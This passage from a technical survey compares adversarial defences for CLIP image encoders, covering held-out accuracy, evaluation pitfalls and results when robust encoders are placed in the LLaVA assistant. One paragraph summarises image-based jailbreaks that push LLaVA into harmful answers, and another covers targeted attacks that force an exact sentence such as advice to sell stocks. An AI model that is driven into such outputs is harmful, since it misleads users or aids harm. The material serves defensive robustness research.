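$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The unattacked picture is one of the allowed values of $z$, so a low loss also means that clean embeddings have barely moved. Schlarmann and colleagues prove what follows for any text $t$, including class names that never appeared in training. If $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ is the encoder after fine-tuning, then

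$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right) \big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

For example, if both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, the picture's similarity to any text can have changed by at most $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. On clean ImageNet pictures, the mean squared distance between FARE's embeddings and the originals was 47.6 after training at 4/255, which corresponds to a distance of about 6.9. To limit the change in similarity to 0.1 at that distance, the theorem requires embeddings of length 138, presumably far longer than CLIP's. Even a change of 0.1 is large compared with the average similarity between clean ImageNet pictures and their own class prompts, which *Quality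 Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports as 0.285 for a smaller CLIP.

The theorem also applies to one image at a time. Training on ImageNet keeps embeddings in place for images like ImageNet's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for satellite images. The theorem explains why FARE should disturb unseen classes less than TeCoA does (TeCoA's mean squared distance was 292.7), but experiments are needed to measure how much less.

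### ImageNet against the other thirteen datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues used both methods to train the large ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on ImageNet, at two attack sizes. The averages below cover 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Other 13, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other 13, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
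| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

TeCoA trained at 2/255 gained 5.3 points on clean ImageNet pictures and lost an average of 13.1 on the other datasets. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but TeCoA was also trained on ImageNet's labels, unlike the original CLIP. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on STL-10 and Caltech-101, which both contain everyday objects, and by 27 or 28 points on the flowers and cars datasets.

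Under attack, the TeCoA and FARE models trained at 4/255 differ by 11 points on ImageNet and by half a point on the other datasets, and most of that half-point comes from a single two-class dataset. FARE has a much smaller held-out gap (0.9 points, against 12.4 for TeCoA), but only because it scores lower on ImageNet. The two models resist attacks on unfamiliar datasets about equally well, so the smaller gap is not evidence that FARE's robustness transfers far better.

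The same thing happened at smaller attack sizes. With training and testing both at 2/255, TeCoA led by 62.3% to 46.1% on ImageNet, but by 43.6% to 43.1% on average across the held-out datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues ran a third comparison at 1/255 with a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, and included the model that Mao and colleagues had released.

| Trained and attacked at 1/255 | ImageNet, attacked | Other 13, attacked | Other 13, clean |
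|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, as first released | 35.8% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 53.2% | 38.2% | 53.1% |
| FARE | 32.9% | 38.0% | 60.5% |

Retraining TeCoA with better settings added 17.4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet but none on the other datasets. Testing only on ImageNet would not have revealed that the improvement failed to transfer.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes TeCoA as generalising poorly to classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data. This is fair for clean accuracy, where FARE leads by about 7 points in all three comparisons. The criticism has much less support on attacked images, because although TeCoA's robustness drops outside ImageNet, it is still about the same as FARE's.

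Schlarmann and colleagues used the held-out datasets to help choose the learning rate. They trained small FARE models and compared them on ImageNet and on the average of the other datasets. The higher rate gave 20.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 14.8% for the lower rate, and slightly higher robust accuracy on the other datasets. They picked the lower rate because it kept 4.2 more points of clean accuracy on those datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about this kind of leak, but a choice between two learning rates can't explain FARE's 7-point lead over TeCoA, especially as the settings suited TeCoA better than its original ones.

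### Are the class texts to blame?

FARE differs from TeCoA in several ways at once, so its better clean accuracy does not prove that the fixed list of prompts lowers clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues ran a closer test. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a text term to FARE's loss. The text is a caption of about 50 words that another AI model wrote in advance for each ImageNet photograph. They also trained a version with class labels in place of the captions.

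| Trained and attacked at 4/255, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, attacked | Other 16, attacked | Other 16, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 20.0% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| FARE plus class labels | 26.9% | 23.3% | 49.7% |
| FARE plus captions (QT-AFT) | 19.6% | 25.8% | 51.6% |

Labels helped mostly on ImageNet, while captions helped only on the other datasets. The change was largest where the theory predicts a large change. Accuracy on clean pictures of cars was 27.4% with labels and 40.1% with captions. The choice of text therefore matters, but part of the captions' benefit may come from the knowledge they carry from a second, well-trained model.

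(QT-AFT's held-out average is higher than its ImageNet score, which does not mean that it does better on unfamiliar data. ImageNet has a thousand classes and several of the other datasets have ten or fewer, so guessing right is easier there.)

QT-AFT lost its advantage on a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, where it averaged 24.7% over 12 held-out datasets, slightly less than TeCoA and FARE. It still beat both on most of the datasets, and its average was lower because of one two-class dataset.

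The class texts can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because FARE loses accuracy without using any. The clearest case is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The original CLIP classified 62.6% of its clean images correctly, compared with 22.5% for TeCoA trained at 4/255 and 18.3% for FARE. Both methods fine-tuned CLIP only on ImageNet photographs, few of which resemble satellite images of farmland. This result shows the gap in the theorem, because FARE trains the model to preserve its embeddings of ImageNet photographs, not of satellite images.

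### Moving the encoder into LLaVA

The tests so far change the dataset but keep the task, which is always to pick one class from a list. The task can also be changed by using LLaVA, an assistant that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder with a robust one, changed nothing else, and did no further training.

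The table gives results for two of the four benchmarks. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture, and scores can exceed 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions (CIDEr), clean | COCO captions, attacked at 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, clean | VQAv2 questions, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
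| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Robustness learned from ImageNet classification carries over to captioning and question answering. FARE loses about half as much clean performance as TeCoA, which fits the argument about embedding length, since length affects LLaVA's output but not CLIP's classification. However, FARE's loss controls only the one embedding that summarises the whole image, while LLaVA uses outputs from the encoder's second-last layer, which the theorem does not cover. Schlarmann and colleagues found no improvement from training on all of the encoder's final outputs, so controlling the summary embedding seems to be enough, though they did not prove this.

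They also tested attacks that make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, these succeeded every time with the original encoder and in none of 150 attempts with either encoder trained at that size. Wang and colleagues, in *Double Visual Defense*, warn that this measure favours encoders that make LLaVA ignore the picture, because any irrelevant caption counts as a successful defence. When they raised the attack size to 16/255, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against TeCoA and 65.0% against FARE. But TeCoA's captions scored lower at 4/255, where no attack succeeded against either encoder, with a CIDEr of 65.2 compared with 80.4 for FARE. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA gained its resistance by becoming less useful.

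Image-based jailbreaks also test the defence against an attack not used in training. The attacker alters a picture so that LLaVA will comply with harmful requests, and may change pixels by far more than in training. With unaltered images, LLaVA gave harmful answers to between 12 and 14 of 40 requests, depending on the encoder. When pixels could change by up to 16/255, the count was 24 with the original encoder, 14 with the robust encoder TeCoA and 15 with FARE, which is also robust. At 64/255, it was 36 with the original and 23 with either robust encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind are still improving.

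### Adversarial training from the start on web data

If fine-tuning on ImageNet ties a model to that dataset, one remedy is to avoid fine-tuning on it. Wang and colleagues did this with ΔCLIP, the web-trained model that scored 88.0% on attacked Stanford Cars. They trained it to match pictures to captions, as in the original CLIP, but with an attacker altering each picture to break the match. Results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are better evidence of why ΔCLIP succeeded than the Stanford Cars result. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier ImageNet classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places.

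| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A, clean | ImageNet-A, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

The attack size is 4/255 throughout. On clean ImageNet-A pictures, the original CLIP scored 70.8%, TeCoA scored 51 points lower, and FARE scored 47 points lower. Distorted class texts can't explain TeCoA's drop, because ImageNet-A takes its class names from ImageNet, TeCoA trained on all of them, and only the pictures were different.

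The ImageNet-A result supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion of overfitting, which they attribute to ImageNet's lack of diversity. Results on nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet, including cars, flowers and aircraft, also support their suggestion. On average across those nine, ΔCLIP classified 56.3% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 23.3% for TeCoA and 23.8% for FARE. ΔCLIP's lead is roughly twice as large there as on ImageNet.

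Differences other than model size (ViT-H instead of ViT-L) and captions also obscure the cause. ΔCLIP takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Its last training stage used attacks of 8/255, twice the size used for TeCoA and FARE, and it had an extra training objective, writing captions. It processed about 5.8 billion training examples, compared with about 2.6 million in two passes over ImageNet.

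The effect of resolution can be estimated from the same paper. OpenAI released the original CLIP in both resolutions, and the 336-pixel version scored 6.7 points higher on ImageNet-A and 2.8 points higher on ObjectNet. The higher resolution probably helped ΔCLIP, but by much less than its lead. No similar comparison exists for model size or attack size. Fine-tuning the same ViT-H model on ImageNet alone, with the same attacks, would show how much of the lead is due to the training data.

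More varied training data doesn't always improve robustness. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 encoder with seven methods on ImageNet, and then again on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. For six of the seven methods, average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was lower after training on CC3M. It fell from 30.2% to 25.9% for TeCoA, from 32.7% to 30.1% for FARE, and from 39.1% to 35.1% for their new method, TRAG.

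The 16 datasets include ImageNet, which gives models trained on it an unfair advantage. This could explain TRAG's whole drop only if its ImageNet score fell by 64 points, which is almost certainly more than the score it started with. The training objectives also differed between the two runs. Still, if ImageNet's problem is a lack of diversity, a few million web images don't fix it, and ΔCLIP's success may depend on having billions.

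EuroSAT remains a problem even then. ΔCLIP classified only 5.0% of attacked satellite images correctly, fewer than TeCoA (6.5%) or FARE (11.1%).

### The successors in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, had already warned that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP may overfit. Their method, PMG-AFT, trains the new encoder to give similar predictions to the original CLIP's. Most later methods also use the original model as a guide in some way, and differ in what they try to preserve:

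- *AGFT* (2026), an earlier method from Cui's group, replaces ImageNet's hard labels with the original model's own spread of probabilities over the classes.
- Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, arrange the classes in a tree (fox, canine, carnivore) and attack every level of it during training. They found that encoders trained only against confusion between the narrowest classes did poorly when the task was to name the broader ones, even on ImageNet's own pictures.
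- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on a classification dataset departs too far from how CLIP first learned. Its method, AdvFLYP, uses captioned web pictures instead.
- TRAG penalises some movements of an embedding more than others. It works out which directions matter by nudging the input to the text encoder and recording how the text's embedding responds.

The table lists their results on attacked images, along with TeCoA's score in the same test. Dong et al. and Cui et al. include ImageNet in their published averages, so the held-out means here are recalculated without it where it was training data. The AGFT and AdvFLYP figures come from tests by Cui et al.

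| Method | Training data | Attack size | Encoder | ImageNet | Held-out mean | TeCoA's held-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT (2025) | ImageNet with generated captions | 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 19.6% | 25.8% (16 datasets) | 21.8% |
| Class tree, Dong and colleagues | ImageNet | 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | 49.1% | 45.1% (14 datasets) | 38.7% |
| AGFT (2026) | ImageNet | 2/255 | ViT-B/32 | 32.8% | 33.7% (15 datasets) | 26.5% |
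| AdvFLYP (2026) | CC3M | 2/255 | ViT-B/16 | Part of the held-out mean | 29.0% (16 datasets) | 25.9% |
| TRAG (2026) | ImageNet | 2/255 | ViT-B/32 | 41.5% | 34.7% (15 datasets) | 26.5% |

Attack size affects the held-out scores more than the choice of method does, so comparing methods by reading down that column would be a mistake. When Dong and colleagues trained and attacked a simpler version of their model at 4/255 instead of 1/255, its average fell from 44.3% to 19.0%. The undefended model's score also changes with attack size. At 1/255 it still classified 38.5% of attacked STL-10 images correctly, so only part of a defended model's score at that size is due to the defence.

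The last two columns are a better guide. Each successor beats TeCoA by 3 to 8 points on held-out data. This is real progress, but much less than ΔCLIP's lead of more than 30 points on its nine unrelated datasets. None of the successors has restored CLIP's clean accuracy. TRAG averages 58.8% on clean held-out images, compared with 65.9% for the original CLIP.

Including ImageNet in the average overstates how well some methods generalise. TRAG's published average robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher than AGFT's, but its lead is 8.7 points on ImageNet and only 1.0 point on average across the other datasets. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting ImageNet separately from the average of its 15 other datasets.

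A method's new component may also account for only a small part of its improvement. Cui and colleagues replaced TRAG's penalty with one that treats every direction alike, as FARE's does, and kept the rest of the training the same. Average robust accuracy over all 16 datasets fell from 35.1% to 34.4%, still well above FARE's 29.3%. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore came from the rest of TRAG's training, which, unlike FARE's, uses ImageNet's labels. They also examined the strength of the penalty and the choice of texts using averages over the same 16 datasets that they report, so the 0.7-point gap could partly reflect tuning.

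The LLaVA test gives a reason not to choose a robust encoder for an assistant on zero-shot classification accuracy alone. With ViT-L/14 encoders trained and attacked at 2/255, AGFT had a higher average robust classification accuracy than FARE, 46.8% against 45.0%. But inside LLaVA, under the stronger of two attacks on COCO pictures, captions scored 38.4 CIDEr with AGFT's encoder and 70.1 with FARE's. The seven methods fell into two groups on this test. FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG, which all penalise movement of the embedding itself, scored between 70 and 74, and the other four scored between 35 and 43.

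## What zero-shot accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Most comparisons of robust CLIP encoders rely on the average robust accuracy over the held-out datasets. On this measure, FARE scores 32.4% and TeCoA 31.9% when both are trained and attacked at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also published the score on each of their 13 held-out datasets, so the average can be broken down by dataset. The recalculated averages and ratios in this section are derived from the original papers' published scores and do not appear in the papers themselves.

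### Models that always give the same answer

One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, contains microscope images of lymph node tissue. The task is to classify each image as showing a tumour or not, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% on attacked ones. An attack can't improve a classifier's accuracy, so the extra 0.2 points must come from sampling, because the clean score covers every image and the attacked score covers only 1,000. FARE scored the same 50.2% when the attack was half as large. The simplest explanation is that this encoder gives the same answer for nearly every tissue image, and no permitted change to the pixels alters that answer.

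Results from Waseda and colleagues support this. On their own sample of PCAM images, four robust encoders all scored 48.0% without any attack. These were FARE and PMG-AFT in one model size, and FARE and TeCoA in a larger one. Four different encoders are unlikely to tie like this unless they all assigned every image to the same class, and that class made up 48% of the sample. A count of each model's predictions by class would show whether this happened, but neither paper reports one.

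The original CLIP is barely better at the task, with 52.0% on clean images, but it scored 0.0% under attack. Its answers do depend on the image, so an attacker can change them by altering the image. Robust accuracy can therefore fall below chance, even to zero, for a poor model that responds to the image, while a model that ignores the image stays at 50%. The test on PCAM was also weaker than on the other datasets, because one of the two attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used doesn't work with only two classes.

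Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%, and FARE's lead shrinks from 0.5 points to less than 0.1. Nearly all of the lead came from PCAM, where neither model does better than chance.

PCAM, a two-class dataset, can also decide a ranking. On the larger encoder, QT-AFT came last of the three methods on the published average, but without PCAM it comes first, with 24.3% against 23.5% for FARE and 22.9% for TeCoA. QT-AFT was the only method clearly above chance on clean PCAM images, at 60.7%, but attacks cut its accuracy to 28.4%, while TeCoA and FARE stayed at 47.2% and 48.0%.

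EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, has ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy. FARE's accuracy fell from 18.3% on clean images to 11.1% under attack, and TeCoA's fell from 22.5% to 6.6%. FARE's higher score under attack could mean that it resists attacks better, or only that it favours one or two answers whatever the image shows. Because clean accuracy is so low, we can infer very little about robustness on satellite images from the scores under attack.

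For clean images, there is a standard correction. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, the rescaled score is

$$a' = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Rescaling accuracy against chance turns 50% on PCAM into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. It doesn't work for attacked images, because TeCoA's 6.6% on EuroSAT would become negative, making it look worse than a model that ignores the image. It is safer to report the robust score unchanged, alongside the score of a model that always gives the same answer.

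### Competence and resistance

Robust accuracy mixes two things: whether the model recognises what is in the picture, and whether it keeps the right answer under attack. The attacker is free to leave a picture unchanged, so a picture only counts as robust if the model also gets it right without an attack. On any fixed set of pictures, then,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times P(\text{right under attack} \mid \text{right when clean})$$

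Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the second factor, the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. The table lists this share for four of the datasets and for the average without PCAM, with both models trained and attacked at 4/255.

| | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | TeCoA, kept | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | FARE, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 76.1% | 55.2% | 73% | 87.1% | 50.7% | 58% |
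| Stanford Cars | 37.9% | 8.4% | 22% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 20% |
| EuroSAT | 22.5% | 6.6% | 29% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 61% |
| PCAM | 50.0% | 44.0% | 88% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 100% |
| Average of the 12 datasets other than PCAM | 54.6% | 30.9% | 57% | 62.1% | 31.0% | 50% |

TeCoA and FARE are level on robust accuracy, but FARE has the higher clean accuracy, so TeCoA keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack. TeCoA's ratio of robust to clean accuracy is higher on 11 of the 12 datasets, all except EuroSAT, where the ratio is least informative. The size of TeCoA's advantage depends on the averaging method. Averaging the 12 separate ratios, instead of dividing average robust accuracy by average clean accuracy, gives 49% for TeCoA and 46% for FARE.

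The ratio also changes how the held-out gap looks. TeCoA's robust accuracy is 13 points lower on the 12 datasets than on ImageNet, which suggests that much of its robustness stays behind. But it keeps 59% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet and 57% on the others. What fails to transfer is mostly the ability to recognise the pictures, since clean accuracy falls from 75.2% to 54.6%. (The comparison flatters the held-out side somewhat, because an attacker has a thousand classes to push an ImageNet picture towards and usually far fewer elsewhere.)

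The ratio can be a bad guide for choosing a model. On Stanford Cars it slightly favours TeCoA, but FARE is more accurate both with and without an attack, so FARE is the better choice. On Oxford Pets the choice depends on which accuracy matters more to the user, because FARE is better on clean images and TeCoA on attacked ones. The ratio suits the narrower question of whether training made the model's existing abilities harder to attack.

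The ratio of robust to clean accuracy can mislead even as a measure of resistance to attack, because a model with low clean accuracy may be right only on the easy pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A recognises 80 of 100 pictures and still recognises 44 of them under attack, a ratio of 55%. Model B recognises only the 40 easiest pictures and still recognises 28 of them under attack, a ratio of 70%. If 32 of A's 44 are among those same 40 easy pictures, A keeps 80% of them and is more resistant than B on the pictures B can recognise. A's ratio is lower only because it also recognised 40 harder pictures and lost most of those under attack. TeCoA and FARE could differ in this way, given FARE's lead of more than 7 points in clean accuracy.

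A fairer comparison would count only the images that both models classify correctly when clean. This requires results for each image, all from the same sample. The ratios above are approximate because the clean and attacked scores come from different samples.

### Zero-shot does not have to mean unseen

A zero-shot test may still use classes or pictures that the model was trained on. Two of the 13 datasets, ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch, take their classes from ImageNet, so TeCoA trained on their class names and only the pictures are held out.

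TeCoA beats FARE on both datasets under attack, by 1.3 points on ImageNet-R and 3.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. Without these two datasets and PCAM, FARE leads by 30.0% to 29.5%. FARE's overall lead ranges from almost nothing to half a point depending on which datasets are included, so the result is best read as a tie.

Another overlap comes from Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. Several groups use it for adversarial training because it takes much less compute than the full dataset. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness*, trained TGA-ZSR on it and reported an average over 16 datasets. One of these is Tiny-ImageNet, which they acknowledge is not a strict zero-shot test. Another is the full ImageNet, which they count as zero-shot although the training classes came from it. Excluding both datasets makes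 little difference to their main comparison, reducing TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT from 9.6 points on the published average to 9.2.

A third kind of exposure happens before any defence is applied, because some of the web pictures that CLIP learned from may closely resemble the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured this with LAION-400M, a public collection that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. They found that 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet's own training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in the collection, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate.

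That correlation doesn't show that similar pictures cause the high scores, because common objects drawn in a common style may simply be easier. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues intervened on the training data:

1. They started from about 200 million LAION pictures, with most duplicates within the collection already removed, and added ImageNet's training pictures.
2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
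3. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one, 8.3 million in all.
4. They trained CLIP again from scratch on what remained.

Removing very similar training pictures reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative loss of 10.8%. The relative loss was 4.8% on ImageNet-R and less than 1% on the four other test sets. Based on the usual trend among models trained only on ImageNet, a model with this one's ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Very similar training pictures therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

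The experiment removed training sketches that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many others, including sketches of cats and other dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't claim to have measured performance on an unfamiliar kind of picture, and they doubt that anyone could clearly separate sketches from other images in a web collection. They also retrained CLIP on LAION rather than OpenAI's own data, and tested only clean accuracy.

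This exposure matters less when comparing defences that start from the same CLIP model, such as TeCoA and FARE, because both inherit the same exposure. The web pictures were not attacked either, and the original CLIP scores about zero under a strong attack however familiar the pictures are. So although the ability to recognise the pictures comes from pre-training, the resistance to attack has to come from the defence. The exposure matters more when interpreting a single score. If a defended model classifies 41% of attacked ImageNet-R pictures correctly, its robustness extends beyond the defence's own training pictures, but the score doesn't show that it extends to kinds of pictures absent from pre-training. The exposure also no longer cancels out in comparisons with models that had different pre-training, such as ΔCLIP.

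Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no near-duplicates of ObjectNet's 18,574 pictures in either LAION-400M or ImageNet's training set, so ObjectNet is a better test of transfer to new pictures than ImageNet-Sketch.

### The attack is part of the score

Weak attacks inflate robust accuracy, so researchers often use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that adjust their own step sizes. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Yu and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, 100 steps of ordinary PGD, and the CW attack, an older method that searches for a small change that causes an error. All the models below except the original CLIP were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and all attacks had size 1/255.

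| Average over 16 datasets | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 28.1% | Not reported | 26.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 32.5% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.1% | 40.5% | 30.9% (different training settings) |

When AutoAttack replaces PGD, the average accuracy of TeCoA and PMG-AFT falls by less than two percentage points. TGA-ZSR falls by 11, and its lead over PMG-AFT shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.08. The remaining lead comes from Tiny-ImageNet, the training dataset. Without it, PMG-AFT has the higher AutoAttack average, at 29.9% to TGA-ZSR's 29.6%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that TGA-ZSR's improvement is limited under AutoAttack.

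The last row, however, compares attacks on two differently trained models. TGA-ZSR uses attention maps, which record how strongly each part of a picture matches the text for its class. One term in its loss keeps the map of an attacked picture close to the original CLIP's map of the clean one. A second term does the same for clean pictures only, and Yu and colleagues cut its weight from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack test. Adding this second term raised average robust accuracy under PGD from 31.7% to 42.0%, a surprisingly large gain for a term that uses no attacked pictures. The term may make PGD's search less effective without making the model much harder to fool, but this is a guess because the paper gives no AutoAttack score for the main model.

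Waseda and colleagues provide some support for it. When they retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and attacked it at 4/255, its accuracy on held-out datasets averaged 15.8% under ten steps of PGD but only 0.16% under CW. The clean scores in the two tests nearly match, so both probably used the same encoder. The four other methods in the comparison all stayed above 22% under CW. But Yu and colleagues reported 40.5% for TGA-ZSR under CW. The papers differ in training data and attack size, and perhaps in how they ran the attack, so we can't tell which result would hold for the original model.

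The top row of the table is a useful check on the attack. The original CLIP still classified 26.1% of attacked STL-10 pictures correctly under PGD, but only 0.03% under AutoAttack. The higher score therefore reflects PGD's failure to find most of the successful changes, not natural robustness. If an undefended model scores well above zero, either the attack is too weak or the permitted change is too small, and the defended models' scores are probably inflated as well.

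But a score near zero for the undefended model doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough. Schlarmann and colleagues compared an older attack with their own on OpenFlamingo, an assistant that, like LLaVA, uses CLIP's encoder to describe pictures. They scored its captions for 200 pictures attacked at 2/255.

| Encoder in OpenFlamingo | Older single attack (CIDEr) | Combined attack (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|
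| Original CLIP | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |

The older attack left the defended encoder with more than twice the score that the newer one did, although it looks adequate in the top row alone. An attack tuned on undefended models can miss weaknesses that remain after training, which is one reason to prefer adaptive attacks. The newer attack was also much faster, averaging 40 minutes instead of about five hours, because it tries quick attacks first and runs slower ones only on the images where the quick ones fail.

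Waseda and colleagues found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers were substantially stronger than the same attacks computed with 16-bit numbers, so the tests in two papers can differ even when the attack and its size are the same.

The prompts affect the score too, even without an attack. The released TeCoA encoder scored 75.2% on clean ImageNet pictures in one paper and 69.3% in the other, and FARE scored 70.4% and 64.4%. Waseda and colleagues used only 1,000 pictures, but the resulting sampling error is too small to explain a six-point difference. The most likely reason is that Schlarmann and colleagues averaged several prompts per class, while Waseda and colleagues describe using one. A six-point gap between two defences from different papers may therefore have nothing to do with the defences.

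Papers still vary in the range of attacks they test against. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) compares its method with earlier ones under PGD, CW and AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) trains on Tiny-ImageNet and uses only PGD when comparing methods across attack sizes.

### What to report beside the average

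Most of the missing information fits in a few lines. For FARE, trained and attacked at 4/255, they would look like this:

| | FARE |
|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy, 13 datasets | 32.4%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points |
| Average clean accuracy | 61.1% |
| Original CLIP, same datasets | 73.1% clean, 0.0% attacked |
| Best dataset under attack | STL-10, 74.4% |
| Worst dataset under attack | FGVC Aircraft, 2.6% |
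| Datasets close to chance under attack | PCAM, 50.2% (chance 50%); EuroSAT, 11.1% (chance about 10%) |

The average is not typical of any one dataset. Four of the 13 datasets (STL-10, Caltech-101, Oxford Pets and PCAM) supply 57% of the summed scores, and replacing two of them with fine-grained datasets like cars or aircraft would give the same model a much lower average. The score on the worst dataset should be reported separately, because an attacker can choose where to attack, and it should appear beside the clean score. FARE correctly classifies only 22.0% of the aircraft images without an attack, and the original CLIP only 31.8%, so some of the weakness was there before the defence.

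Full per-dataset scores let readers make corrections like those above and catch errors they could not find from the average alone. *Confidence-Aware Weighting* makes a small error of this kind in its comparison of attack sizes. It lists 15 scores for the original CLIP and an average of 3.65%, but the scores average 3.85%. The 15 scores match those Yu and colleagues published for the same model, and 3.65% is the average Yu and colleagues gave for those 15 datasets plus ImageNet.

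The standard error in the table covers only the choice of test pictures, and it is already large enough that FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA could easily be luck. Training the same method again adds variation that most of these papers don't report. Yu and colleagues give standard deviations for TGA-ZSR under PGD of 0.12 points for the average and up to 0.76 for a single dataset, but none for the methods they compare it with. Small changes in settings can affect accuracy far more than either source of variation. When Yu and colleagues raised the weight of TGA-ZSR's first attention term from 0.08 to 0.09, average robust accuracy under PGD fell from 42.0% to 32.3%, slightly below PMG-AFT.

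## Predicting held-out robustness from held-in robustness

Testing a defence on many held-out benchmarks is slow, and it would be unnecessary if the held-in score already determined the held-out score. OODRobustBench (Li et al., ICML 2024) shows how well the held-in score predicts the held-out score for image classifiers. It covers 706 models, including 635 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues took 187 of the models from public collections and published work and trained the rest.

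The benchmark involves about 60,700 adversarial evaluations, which works out at 86 per model:

- the original test images, attacked as in training
- four new image collections with the same classes, attacked as in training
- 15 corruptions such as fog and blur, each at five strengths, attacked as in training
- the original images under six attacks that were absent from training

The published total of 23 dataset shifts consists of four collections for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet and the 15 corruptions. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster. On the original images, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

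### How much robustness the models lost

The table gives the average drop in robust accuracy. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the overall size of the change to a picture, instead of the change to each pixel.

| Training data and attack limit | Loss on new images (points) | Loss under new attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
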